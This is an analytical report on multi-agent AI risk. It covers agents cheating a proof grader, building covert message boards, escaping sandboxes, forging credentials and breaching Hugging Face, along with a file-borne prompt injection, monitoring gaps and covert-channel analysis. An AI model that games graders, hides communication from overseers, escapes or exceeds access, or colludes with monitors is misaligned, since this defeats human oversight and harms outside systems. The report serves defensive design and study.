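Paglieri and colleagues sorted the agents into four groups:

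| Group | Share of agents | Behaviour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exploiters | 9% | Ignored the rule and used the exploit |
| Converts | 5% | Held back at first, then cheated |
| Whistleblowers | 24% | Refused to cheat, and warned others or complained |
| Unaware | 62% | Kept working on honest proofs |

Of the 38 agents that noticed the exploit, 14 used it and 24 objected. There was far less copying than in Vaid's experiments, although the model and tasks were different.

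Nobody had asked the whistleblowers to police the other agents. Prover-beta audited the library and privately told three agents that the proofs were fake. Prover-rho confirmed that the trick worked, declined to use it, and posted a warning on the public board. Others went on strike or demanded that the organizers take away the cheaters' credit. Even some agents that had adopted the trick reported the flaw and suggested repairs. The agents sent many of these complaints to a feedback endpoint that they believed reached the organizers, but nobody read it until after the run.

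### What the channels contributed

The Next Web concludes that cutting off communication would not have prevented the cheating and would only have removed the audit. This is partly right, since prover-theta found the flaw through its own work. In the 27 minutes available, the 14 cheaters spent at most 14 × 27 = 378 agent-minutes faking proofs for 34 problems, or about 11 minutes per problem. At that rate, prover-theta alone could have faked proofs for all 34 in a little over six hours.

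But the agents shared that pool of problems, so removing the library and the messages would not have isolated them. If each agent had had its own copy of the problems, a cheat would have spoiled only that agent's results, and the honest agents could have continued. The 13 other cheaters would also have had to find the trick themselves. The study had no comparison group without channels, so nobody knows how many would have. The Next Web reports that the behaviour recurred in independent runs, which makes a fluke unlikely but doesn't show how many agents would have found the trick alone.

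The audit also did not require the solvers to be able to talk to one another. A separate agent with read-only access to every submission could have done what prover-beta did and reported to a person. Even a program that only counted accepted proofs might have detected the exploit, because the solving rate nearly doubled, from about 0.65 problems a minute before it to 1.26 afterwards, although the remaining problems were presumably harder.

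The strongest evidence for open channels is that 24 agents raised the alarm without being told to. However, even with open channels, 62% of agents never noticed the exploit, because they were busy with their own proofs and it used up the remaining problems too quickly.

### Giving complaints some effect

Paglieri and colleagues do not think better grading alone will solve the problem, because cheaters are fast and persistent enough to stay ahead of repairs. They treat the library as a commons and draw on Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage shared resources such as fisheries. Clark reports that they recommend explicit channels that both people and agents can audit, ways to settle disputes, and sanctions that grow with the offence. In their experiment, agents could not dispute a claim, remove a fake proof from the library, or penalize the agent that submitted it.

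*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) divides the tools for making agents accountable into those for detection, enforcement and recovery, and argues that no single kind is enough. The DeepMind agents could detect the fake proofs but had no tools for enforcement or recovery. If the furniture company's agents shared a library of solutions, one objection could freeze an entry until a reviewer had checked it. Freezing should hide the entry, because most of Vaid's agents copied a cheat even when the record showed that an audit had reversed its acceptance. The company would also have to stop agents from using objections to block honest rivals.

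An auditable channel also has to establish who sent each message. On OpenAI's unofficial board, anyone could post under any name. Wijk and colleagues describe an agent that accidentally impersonated another and set off an unwanted response. At least 19 agents then published cryptographic keys and sent 429 signed messages, but at least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature. An official channel can attach the sender's identity automatically, so agents don't have to devise their own identification system.

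A sender's identity matters because a false claim of authority may do more harm than a bad example. In *The Troy Moment*, Zhang (2026) gave three models software repairs that included a protected test no correct code could pass. No agent edited the test in the 53 runs where agents learned that a peer had done so and got away with it. When a forged message permitted the edit, GPT-5.6 Sol made it in 2 of 7 runs with a full set of tools. In teams of three that shared a message board, agents usually checked one another's claims before relying on them. These small experiments suggest that agents can treat a shared board with some caution.

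### OpenAI's position and its estimate

According to OpenAI's technical report, communication between agents is not inherently problematic but can create risk. The company objects when agents with separate tasks contact one another outside its official collaboration tool.

OpenAI combines official channels with stricter isolation. It is narrowing network access, isolating or replacing the services that its sandboxes share, and writing rules for when staff must respond to unauthorized coordination between agents. It is also expanding its use of monitors that check agents' reasoning and actions for signs of deception, cheating or attempts to get around safeguards. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

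The timing is plausible. About 60 hours passed between the first message on the new board and the first disclosure of files from a Hugging Face server. The monitor would have had about a day and a half to notice something. But OpenAI made the estimate itself, after learning what to look for. The estimate also doesn't cover how many false alarms the monitor would raise on ordinary work.

An alarm would not necessarily have stopped the agents either. On June 27, a security tool detected suspicious network activity, and responders traced it to agents using the package repository as a message board. The on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary.

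OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor flags concerning activity, and expects them to pause the work if they cannot rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes. That would have been fast enough for the Hugging Face attack, but the DeepMind agents used up their problems in 27 minutes. To stop cheating that spreads that quickly, software would have to pause the work before a person looked at it. OpenAI is developing a way to stop evaluations automatically if staff do not respond.

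The estimate supports monitoring more than it supports open channels, because a monitor that reads an agent's reasoning works just as well on an isolated agent. The monitor may also catch the first attempt to build a message board before any other agent finds the board.

### Whether agents would use the official channel

There seems to be no direct evidence on whether official channels reduce unofficial ones. The closest evidence suggests they may increase them, since OpenAI traces its models' improvised channels to training with the official tool. But the models improvised those channels when the tool was switched off, and agents might still prefer the official tool when it is available. A developer could test this by giving the same impossible tasks to agents with and without an official board and counting the notes they leave elsewhere.

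The unofficial boards give a rough indication of how much of the agents' traffic one channel can absorb. OpenAI estimated that the main board carried at least 95% of the unauthorized communication that passed through its package repository during the period Wijk and colleagues studied. The main board held 70,000 messages and files, so the other 5% could still amount to about 3,700. Agents also exchanged some files through outside services. A popular channel therefore does not eliminate the others, even when agents have no reason to think anyone is watching it.

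Whether an agent prefers an official channel probably depends on what it wants. An official help board would have suited the agent that asked for a missing protein database in May, because a person could have supplied the file or cancelled the task. But an agent that wants to trick a grader has good reason to avoid a board that the grader's owners read, so the developer still has to close the other routes. The single-exit design that The Next Web describes depends on closing them, because it inspects only what leaves by that exit.

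Agents also need a way to reach people. In DeepMind's swarm, 24 of 100 agents objected to the cheating, while none of the roughly 1,200 agents on OpenAI's board alerted anyone outside it. The comparison is limited because, as Anderson points out, agents were unlikely to find OpenAI's board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. DeepMind's swarm included agents that had no such intention.

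Giving agents a way to report problems does not ensure that they will use it. All of Zhang's agents could escalate to a human. Claude Fable 5.1 did so in every run when its instructions marked the test as off limits, but in only 6 of 28 runs when they told it to stop if it found a faulty test. GPT-5.6 Sol escalated in only 10 of 53 runs under the first instructions and in none of 14 under the second. The furniture company should therefore tell its agents when to report a problem and check that its chosen model does so.

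### Keeping up with the volume

Agents on OpenAI's main board posted roughly ten messages and files a minute over five days. If a person needed 30 seconds for each, five people would have had to read around the clock. Many posts were cryptic, so 30 seconds is a low estimate.

A sample is enough for some purposes. If reviewers read a random fraction f of the messages, and n messages would each reveal a problem, the chance that they see at least one is

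1 − (1 − f)^n.

Reading 1% of messages gives a 63% chance of catching a problem that appears in 100 messages, but only a 1% chance of catching one that appears in a single message. In the board's first six hours, a 1% sample would have contained about 20 posts, enough to discover that the board existed, but it would probably have missed the one post that contained stolen credentials.

AI monitors can read everything, but they cost money and make mistakes. Wijk and colleagues spent about $400,000 in computing credits on their six-day investigation, or roughly $300 per transcript studied. This included repeated analysis, so routine monitoring should cost less. One of their AI analysts reported a malicious change to Hugging Face's code but didn't make clear that the agent had disguised it with a harmless-looking description. A second analyst flagged the first one's account as possibly overstated,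 partly because other agents on the board had approved the change.

A monitor could thus mistake the group's approval for real permission. Anderson recommends that monitors run on a different model from the agents they watch, ideally one from another model family. He also cites Makins and colleagues, who found that monitoring agents one at a time fails when they split a harmful task among themselves. This finding is a good argument for a common channel, which gathers the pieces in one place.

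Reid and colleagues recommend limiting how much each reviewer checks when people make the final decision. Tired reviewers start to approve requests by reflex, and nobody may notice until something goes wrong. If the queue exceeds the limit, the organization should slow the system down, pause less important agents or add reviewers. It can also insert known errors into the queue to measure how many the reviewers catch. These measures reduce the speed that makes communicating agents attractive.

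### Whether penalties teach concealment

A developer who sees agents misbehave on a monitored channel may want to penalize them in training. Anderson, writing for the Cooperative AI Foundation, warns that adding an AI grader to catch bad behaviour will not solve the problem as long as the behaviour still earns a high reward. Models will be under pressure to misbehave more subtly, or to collude to hide their misbehaviour from the grader.

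A simple example shows why. Suppose that cheating earns a model one extra point and that getting caught costs it two. The monitor catches 90% of open cheating and 10% of hidden cheating, and hiding takes effort worth 0.1 points. Compared with honest work, the average gains are

- open cheating: 1 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.8
- hidden cheating: 1 − 0.1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7.

Training would discourage open cheating but reinforce hidden cheating whenever the model tried it. If the developer fixed the task so that cheating earned nothing, hidden cheating would score −0.3 and honest work would score higher.

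The Hugging Face transcripts fit this concern, though they don't prove it. At least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with the record of their actions, which they believed a grader would read. They made little effort to disguise their reasoning. Wijk and colleagues suggest that this may be because OpenAI tries not to train on its models' reasoning, but they are unsure. Researchers could test the concern directly by training agents with and without penalties for what they write to one another, then measuring how much each group hides. Anderson's warning is based on how training works, not on such a test.

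Reid and colleagues advise developers not to base the training reward on the content of agents' messages or on monitors' scores. OpenAI plans to use reward models, which score behaviour during training, to discourage misaligned conduct. This could teach agents to conceal such conduct, depending partly on how much of it the reward models fail to detect and whether they use the same evidence as the monitors.

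Discarding the runs that a monitor flags does not fully avoid the problem, because successful cheats that the monitor missed stay in the training data and are still rewarded. It is safer to use the flags to find the faulty grader or impossible task behind the cheating, and to fix it before training continues.

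## How isolation is built, tested and verified

An official channel is a safeguard only if the developer has closed the other routes between agents, which is hard to verify. A developer who reports that its agents are isolated may mean that it has closed every channel it knows of, that no other channel exists, or that the agents are not coordinating. Any of these can be true without the others, since agents may leave an open channel unused, and copies of one model can coordinate even when every channel is closed.

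After its repairs on July 6, OpenAI had closed the routes it knew of. It had withdrawn the shared credential, blocked the flawed login paths and limited the kinds of request that agents could send to the package repository. Two days later, according to OpenAI, agents were writing messages in folder names instead of in files.

Anyone can check that a known channel is closed by trying to use it. Ruling out unknown channels is much harder, because it means accounting for everything an agent might do. Only a proof can do that, and only for the system as the proof describes it. Testing shows only that attackers of a certain skill found nothing in the time they had. Coordination between agents is a behaviour, so checking for it requires transcripts and comparisons between runs.

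### The layers, and what stays shared

A virtual machine gives each agent what looks like its own computer, with its own operating system. Containers are lighter but share the operating system's kernel, so one flaw in the kernel can expose everything on the machine. On July 19, OpenAI's agents used a recently published Linux flaw to break out of a container and take over the host machine. OpenAI now requires virtual machines for high-risk code. Virtual machines on the same computer still share the processor and the hypervisor (the program that divides up the computer), so information can leak between them through differences in timing. Virtual machines also don't separate agents that can reach a common service. Anthropic's 45 flaw-hunting agents each had their own virtual machine but worked together through a forum.

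Separate credentials and storage stop agents from opening one another's files and let investigators see which agent wrote what, but the agents still share the service that checks the credentials. In July, agents obtained the key that OpenAI's repository used to sign administrator credentials, which let them forge new ones. Agents from another model later found key material and forging code that earlier agents had left in a part of the repository anyone could read, and used them to regain administrator access in a separate run.

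Network limits are usually lists of approved destinations, which agents still share. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes how this went wrong in Claude Cowork, an assistant that runs in a virtual machine on the user's computer. The machine needed access to Anthropic's servers. An attacker hid instructions and an access key in a file, and Claude followed the instructions, uploading the user's documents to the attacker's Anthropic account. The network filter allowed the upload because it went to an approved address. Anthropic concluded that approving a destination means approving every function available there. Two agents could likewise exchange messages through a file-storage function on an approved site.

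A separate package service for each agent would have removed OpenAI's message board. But if these services fetch packages on demand from a common source, agents may still be able to change what that source contains. One of OpenAI's agents exploited the repository to store a program of its choosing under a trusted name. Any later run that requested the trusted program could have received the substitute, though OpenAI found no run that did. The furniture company could avoid this by fixing the set of packages before work starts and giving each of its ten agents a read-only copy.

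The servers that run the model sit outside every sandbox, so they are easy to overlook. A server may store its intermediate results for the beginning of a prompt and reuse them when another prompt begins the same way, which makes the reply start sooner. If agents share this cache, one can submit a particular text, and another can submit the same text and tell from the delay whether it has been sent before. This requires an agent to call the model itself, for example by starting subagents, and to time the reply. Separate caches close this channel, but the server then has to process the agents' common instructions once for each agent. The agents also still share processors and a queue, so a busy agent can slow the others down.

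### Looking for channels

The search for channels starts with an inventory of everything that two agents can both reach. Richard Kemmerer's shared resource matrix, a method of covert channel analysis from 1983, turns the inventory into a list of suspects. The analyst breaks each shared resource into its attributes, and notes which operations change each attribute and which reveal it. An attribute that one agent can change and another can observe is a possible channel. For a package repository, part of the matrix might look like this:

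| Attribute | How one agent can change it | How another can observe it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contents of files | Upload a file | Download the file |
| Names of folders | Create a folder | List the folders |
| Which packages are stored | Install a new package | See how quickly the same package installs |
| Free space | Store large packages | Get an error when the disk is full |
| Response time | Download heavily | Time its own downloads |

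Blocking uploads addresses only the top row of the table. OpenAI's agents switched to the channel in the second row, which an analyst filling in the table would probably have noticed. After filling it in, the analyst can estimate each channel's capacity and decide which ones to close. The method's weakness is that it covers only the attributes someone thought to list.

An inventory also goes out of date. Anthropic's April 2026 risk update on Claude Mythos Preview describes automatic tests that run when engineers change the infrastructure. The tests try to send traffic between computers that should not be able to reach each other. They work very well for known channels.

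A developer can look for unknown channels by having agents attack the system. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks outside evaluators to have the model under test examine the sandbox's configuration and then try to escape, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox. To test for contact between instances, a developer could instead give one agent a secret word to pass on and tell another to find it. This test is harder for the system to pass than an escape test, because the agents can succeed without leaving their sandboxes.

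Test runs that find no channel only put an upper limit on how often agents could find one. If each run has probability p of finding a channel, the chance that n independent runs all find nothing is (1 − p)^n. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so after n clean runs the developer can be 95% confident that p is below about 3/n. After 1,000 clean runs the limit is 0.3%, which still allows up to 60 successes among 20,000 agents. Lowering the limit to one in 20,000 would take about 60,000 clean runs.

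The result also applies only to the agents that did the testing, and METR's Ajeya Cotra told Axios that agents will be much more capable in six months. According to Anthropic's April update, testing sandboxes with a model works only if the model doesn't deliberately hold back.

Planted markers can reveal a channel between agents that no one was looking for. The developer puts a different random string into each agent's context, then searches for it in everything the other agents read and write. A long string is practically impossible to match by chance, so a match shows that information from one agent's context reached another agent. After Anthropic staff discussed a working attack prompt in a chat channel that some of the company's internal agents could read, Anthropic added a marker to the discussion to find out whether any agent picked up the prompt. The absence of a match is weaker evidence,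 because an agent can pass on information without copying the string.

Comparing logs comes closest to testing noninterference directly. The furniture company could record the commands that the search agent issues in a day, then replay them twice on a fresh copy of the system, once with the login agent active and once without. Replaying a fixed list removes the randomness in the model's choices. If the results differ, the cause is either the login agent or something ordinary, such as the clock. One pair of replays covers only one day's sequence of actions, but noninterference must hold for every possible sequence.

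Logs can also help show whether agents are coordinating, if the developer knows how often agents make the same choices without contact. For example, agents in Anthropic's game-building experiment chose matching branch names. If agents that ran weeks apart on rebuilt machines choose matching names as often as agents working side by side, the agents' similarity explains the matches. More matches among the agents working side by side would point to contact.

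### What a formal proof can add

The best-known proof of separation concerns seL4, a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls memory and decides which program runs next. In 2009, its developers finished proving that the code does what its specification requires. The proof took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026). In 2013, Toby Murray and colleagues added a proof about information flow. They divided the programs on the machine into partitions, specified which partitions may send information to which others, and proved that the kernel allows no other flow.

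A proof can cover every possible sequence of actions by dealing with one step at a time. Write s ∼ t if the search agent cannot tell state s of the machine from state t. The proof has to show that

- if s ∼ t, then step(s) ∼ step(t) whenever both machines take the same step
- a step by the login agent takes any state s to a state that the search agent cannot tell from s.

If both conditions hold in every state the machine can reach, then removing the login agent's actions from a sequence of any length never changes what the search agent sees. A partition that is allowed to send information to the search agent needs a more careful version of the second condition.

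The proof applies only if the processor behaves as modelled and the system starts in the right configuration. Devices must also not write directly into memory, and partitions must take turns on a fixed schedule so that none can affect when another runs. The model leaves out how long operations take and what the processor's caches contain, so the proof covers storage channels but not timing channels.

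If the furniture company ran each of its ten agents in its own seL4 partition, the proof would rule out messages through the kernel. But the agents need packages and a model, so the company would have to permit traffic to the services that supply them. The proof does not cover what those services do, so OpenAI's message board could have worked just as well on seL4.

The next step is to prove separation for the shared services too, and the effort this takes is falling quickly. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, sometimes after repairing bugs it found. Anthropic described the work in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*. Theorem had already used AI to translate the 1,276 statements of a textbook on verified software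 from one proof language to another, which took about two days of human effort instead of an estimated 2.75 years by hand.

The October proofs establish a different kind of property from the seL4 proof. One shows that test programs built from a library for RISC-V processors cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size, as long as they do one thing at a time. Attackers often use memory errors to break into programs, so proofs like this make a sandbox harder to break out of. They don't rule out messages between agents, because even in a repository with no memory errors, one agent can create a folder and another can read its name.

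A proof of noninterference for a simple package service now looks feasible. The difficult part would be choosing the statement to prove, because someone has to decide what counts as observable. If the statement covers file contents but leaves out folder names, the proof can be correct even though agents can still communicate through those names. If an AI system writes the proof, people also need to read the statement themselves. In Google DeepMind's case study, agents got false proofs accepted by changing what the symbols meant.

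### How OpenAI missed the message board

OpenAI's experience shows how a developer can detect a failure of isolation without acting on it. Staff had four chances to notice the board before they finally shut it down:

| Date in 2026 | What staff noticed | What they did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| About May 26 | Agents using the message board and reaching the internet | Did not stop the activity |
| June 27 | A scan of the research network for open services | Traced it to agents using the repository as a message board, and advised that the evaluation need not stop |
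| July 5 | A failed repository with an unauthorized user and plugins | Rebuilt the repository and resumed cyber evaluations on July 7 |
| July 19 | Unusual requests involving the repository's access rights | Stopped the evaluation and disabled the board the next day |

The June alert came two weeks before agents first extracted internal files from Hugging Face. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not understand the board's significance in early July.

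The three later warnings came from a network scan, a crash and the misuse of access rights, not from a monitor looking for messages between agents. Agents that only traded answers might not have set off any alert.

On July 20, responders disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. OpenAI then took the package service out of that environment. By July 25 it had stopped training and running the main model involved.

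Its longer-term plan puts high-risk code behind two layers of network controls, one at the sandbox and one around the whole cluster of computers. It also adds tripwires (planted lures that no honest agent should touch) and automatic probes that check whether the controls still work. The value of a second layer depends on how independent it is from the first. If each layer fails independently in 1% of runs, both fail in 1 run in 10,000. If half of each layer's failures come from a shared cause, such as a configuration error, both fail in about 1 run in 200.

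The escalation rules deal most directly with what went wrong in June. OpenAI is listing the behaviours that staff must escalate, including "unauthorized cross-agent or cross-run coordination", with a response for each level of severity. The rules will also set out who can pause or end a run, so that decision should no longer depend on how serious the person on call thinks a message board is. In August the framework was still under development, and OpenAI had not said how severe it would consider a single note left for another agent.

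### Anthropic's practice and published guidance

Anthropic first limits what an agent can reach, and only then relies on the model's good behaviour. Human approval had proved unreliable, since Claude Code users approved about 93% of the requests it showed them. In Anthropic's experience, widely used components such as hypervisors held up, while the parts it had written itself failed. This is a reason to build package services and network filters from tested software, or to make them the first candidates for formal proof.

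Isolation also made some systems harder to observe. Customers' security software could not inspect activity inside Claude Cowork's virtual machine. Anthropic responded by letting administrators retrieve logs afterwards, but this does not provide live monitoring. A developer who isolates agents therefore has to build monitoring into the sandbox from the start.

On July 30, 2026, Anthropic reported three cases in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during tests, after internet access was mistakenly left open in an outside evaluator's environment. Anthropic acknowledged that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the environment's configuration. It now asks evaluators to verify the configuration before every evaluation, keep access keys outside the sandbox, confirm that tasks are solvable and monitor runs as they happen. Anthropic's new monitor blocks an action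 if the model aggressively probes the sandbox, tries to escape or unexpectedly gets internet access.

These measures overlap a good deal with OpenAI's, but they focus on escape. Anthropic's list for evaluators doesn't include a test of whether one run can leave something for another. Its monitor might also fail to flag an agent that leaves a note in a folder it is allowed to use, which is how OpenAI's first message board began.

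FINOS's *Multi-Agent Isolation and Segmentation*, written for banks and other financial firms, deals with contact between agents more directly. It recommends listing in a table which agents may communicate, separating agents' credentials, storage and caches, logging all messages, and running attack tests aimed at the boundaries between agents. However, it mostly draws these boundaries between types of agent. The furniture company's ten coding agents could count as one type, and would then share everything the guidance recommends separating.

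Anthropic refers readers to government and standards work for the wider management of agents. The US standards institute NIST has a project on agents' identity and authorization. Identity matters to isolation because a log is of little use if ten agents appear in it under one name. Six government agencies, led by Australia's cyber security centre, have issued guidance on adopting agents, and ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI within an organization. The US Defense Department's 1985 criteria went further in one respect by requiring developers of its more secure classes of system to search for covert channels. FINOS doesn't ask for this analysis, although it advises separate caches to prevent one kind of leak.

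### Isolation in developers' risk reports

Anthropic's risk reports include limited contact between instances in the case that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The February 2026 report has a section on constraints that keep complex plans from spreading, and the April update sets out the argument. If an instance came across something that made it pursue a harmful goal, it could recruit others only through code, internal messages or posts, which monitors or employees might read. Current models are poor at inventing ciphers that monitors can't break, so someone would probably notice if a large piece of information reached hundreds of instances over a few days.

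Anthropic accepts that instances have channels to one another, and that models may find unmonitored ones, but expects to notice a plan as it spreads. The argument is somewhat convincing for long, explicit plans that take days to carry out. It does not cover short signals, copies that reach the same decision separately, or irreversible damage.

OpenAI's message board complicates the argument. Information spread through it to hundreds of instances within days, and OpenAI did not intervene, although its staff already knew of an earlier board. Anthropic limited its claim to deployments with safeguards like its own, which OpenAI's agents lacked. But Anthropic's main monitoring system in April did not cover training or most evaluations either, and OpenAI's boards arose in those settings.

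The monitors have known gaps. A METR staff member spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system and found a strategy that it almost never caught. According to a security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the more thorough monitor read 25% of internal traffic involving potentially consequential actions by common coding agents and 0.2% of other internal traffic with signs of tool use. If the monitor has to read both a message and its reply to recognize a coordinated plan, and it samples each independently, it reads both about 6% of the time at the higher rate and four times in a million at the lower one. It has more chances to catch a plan that takes many messages, and a second monitor sends it anything that already looks suspicious.

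The same summary describes an employee's agent that started unmonitored subagents with their permission checks switched off. Anthropic found out when one of the subagents deleted a large number of computing jobs. It believes the deletion was a mistake but has no monitoring record to confirm this. At the end of August, Anthropic reported that it had extended monitoring to most other internal uses of its frontier agents.

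Anthropic also uses Claude models to grade and monitor other Claude models, which could give them a chance to collude. The April update's evidence against collusion is tens of hours of manual review and a few small tests in which a model could have overlooked another instance's bad behaviour. No instance did anything concerning, but Anthropic concedes that the tests were probably not very realistic.

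Testing one instance at a time can also miss behaviour that depends on several. As an exercise, Anthropic trained a model to insert bugs into code only after several sessions had used the same memory file. Anthropic's alignment audit did not flag the model, although its monitoring caught the bugs.

The August report depends heavily on the premise that models have little ability to evade oversight. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if this one did. Mowshowitz thinks the premise is probably true for now, but doubts that Anthropic would notice every problem, since it found its own July incidents only after OpenAI's disclosure prompted a search. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low",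 citing the recent cybersecurity incidents.

Outside review may help settle how far such claims hold. Anthropic has given METR an initial eight weeks of access to transcripts and staff to examine its incidents, compared with the six days that outside investigators spent at OpenAI. Anthropic could also directly test its argument about plans spreading between instances by planting a harmless but conspicuous plan in one internal session and counting how many other instances picked it up before anyone raised the alarm.
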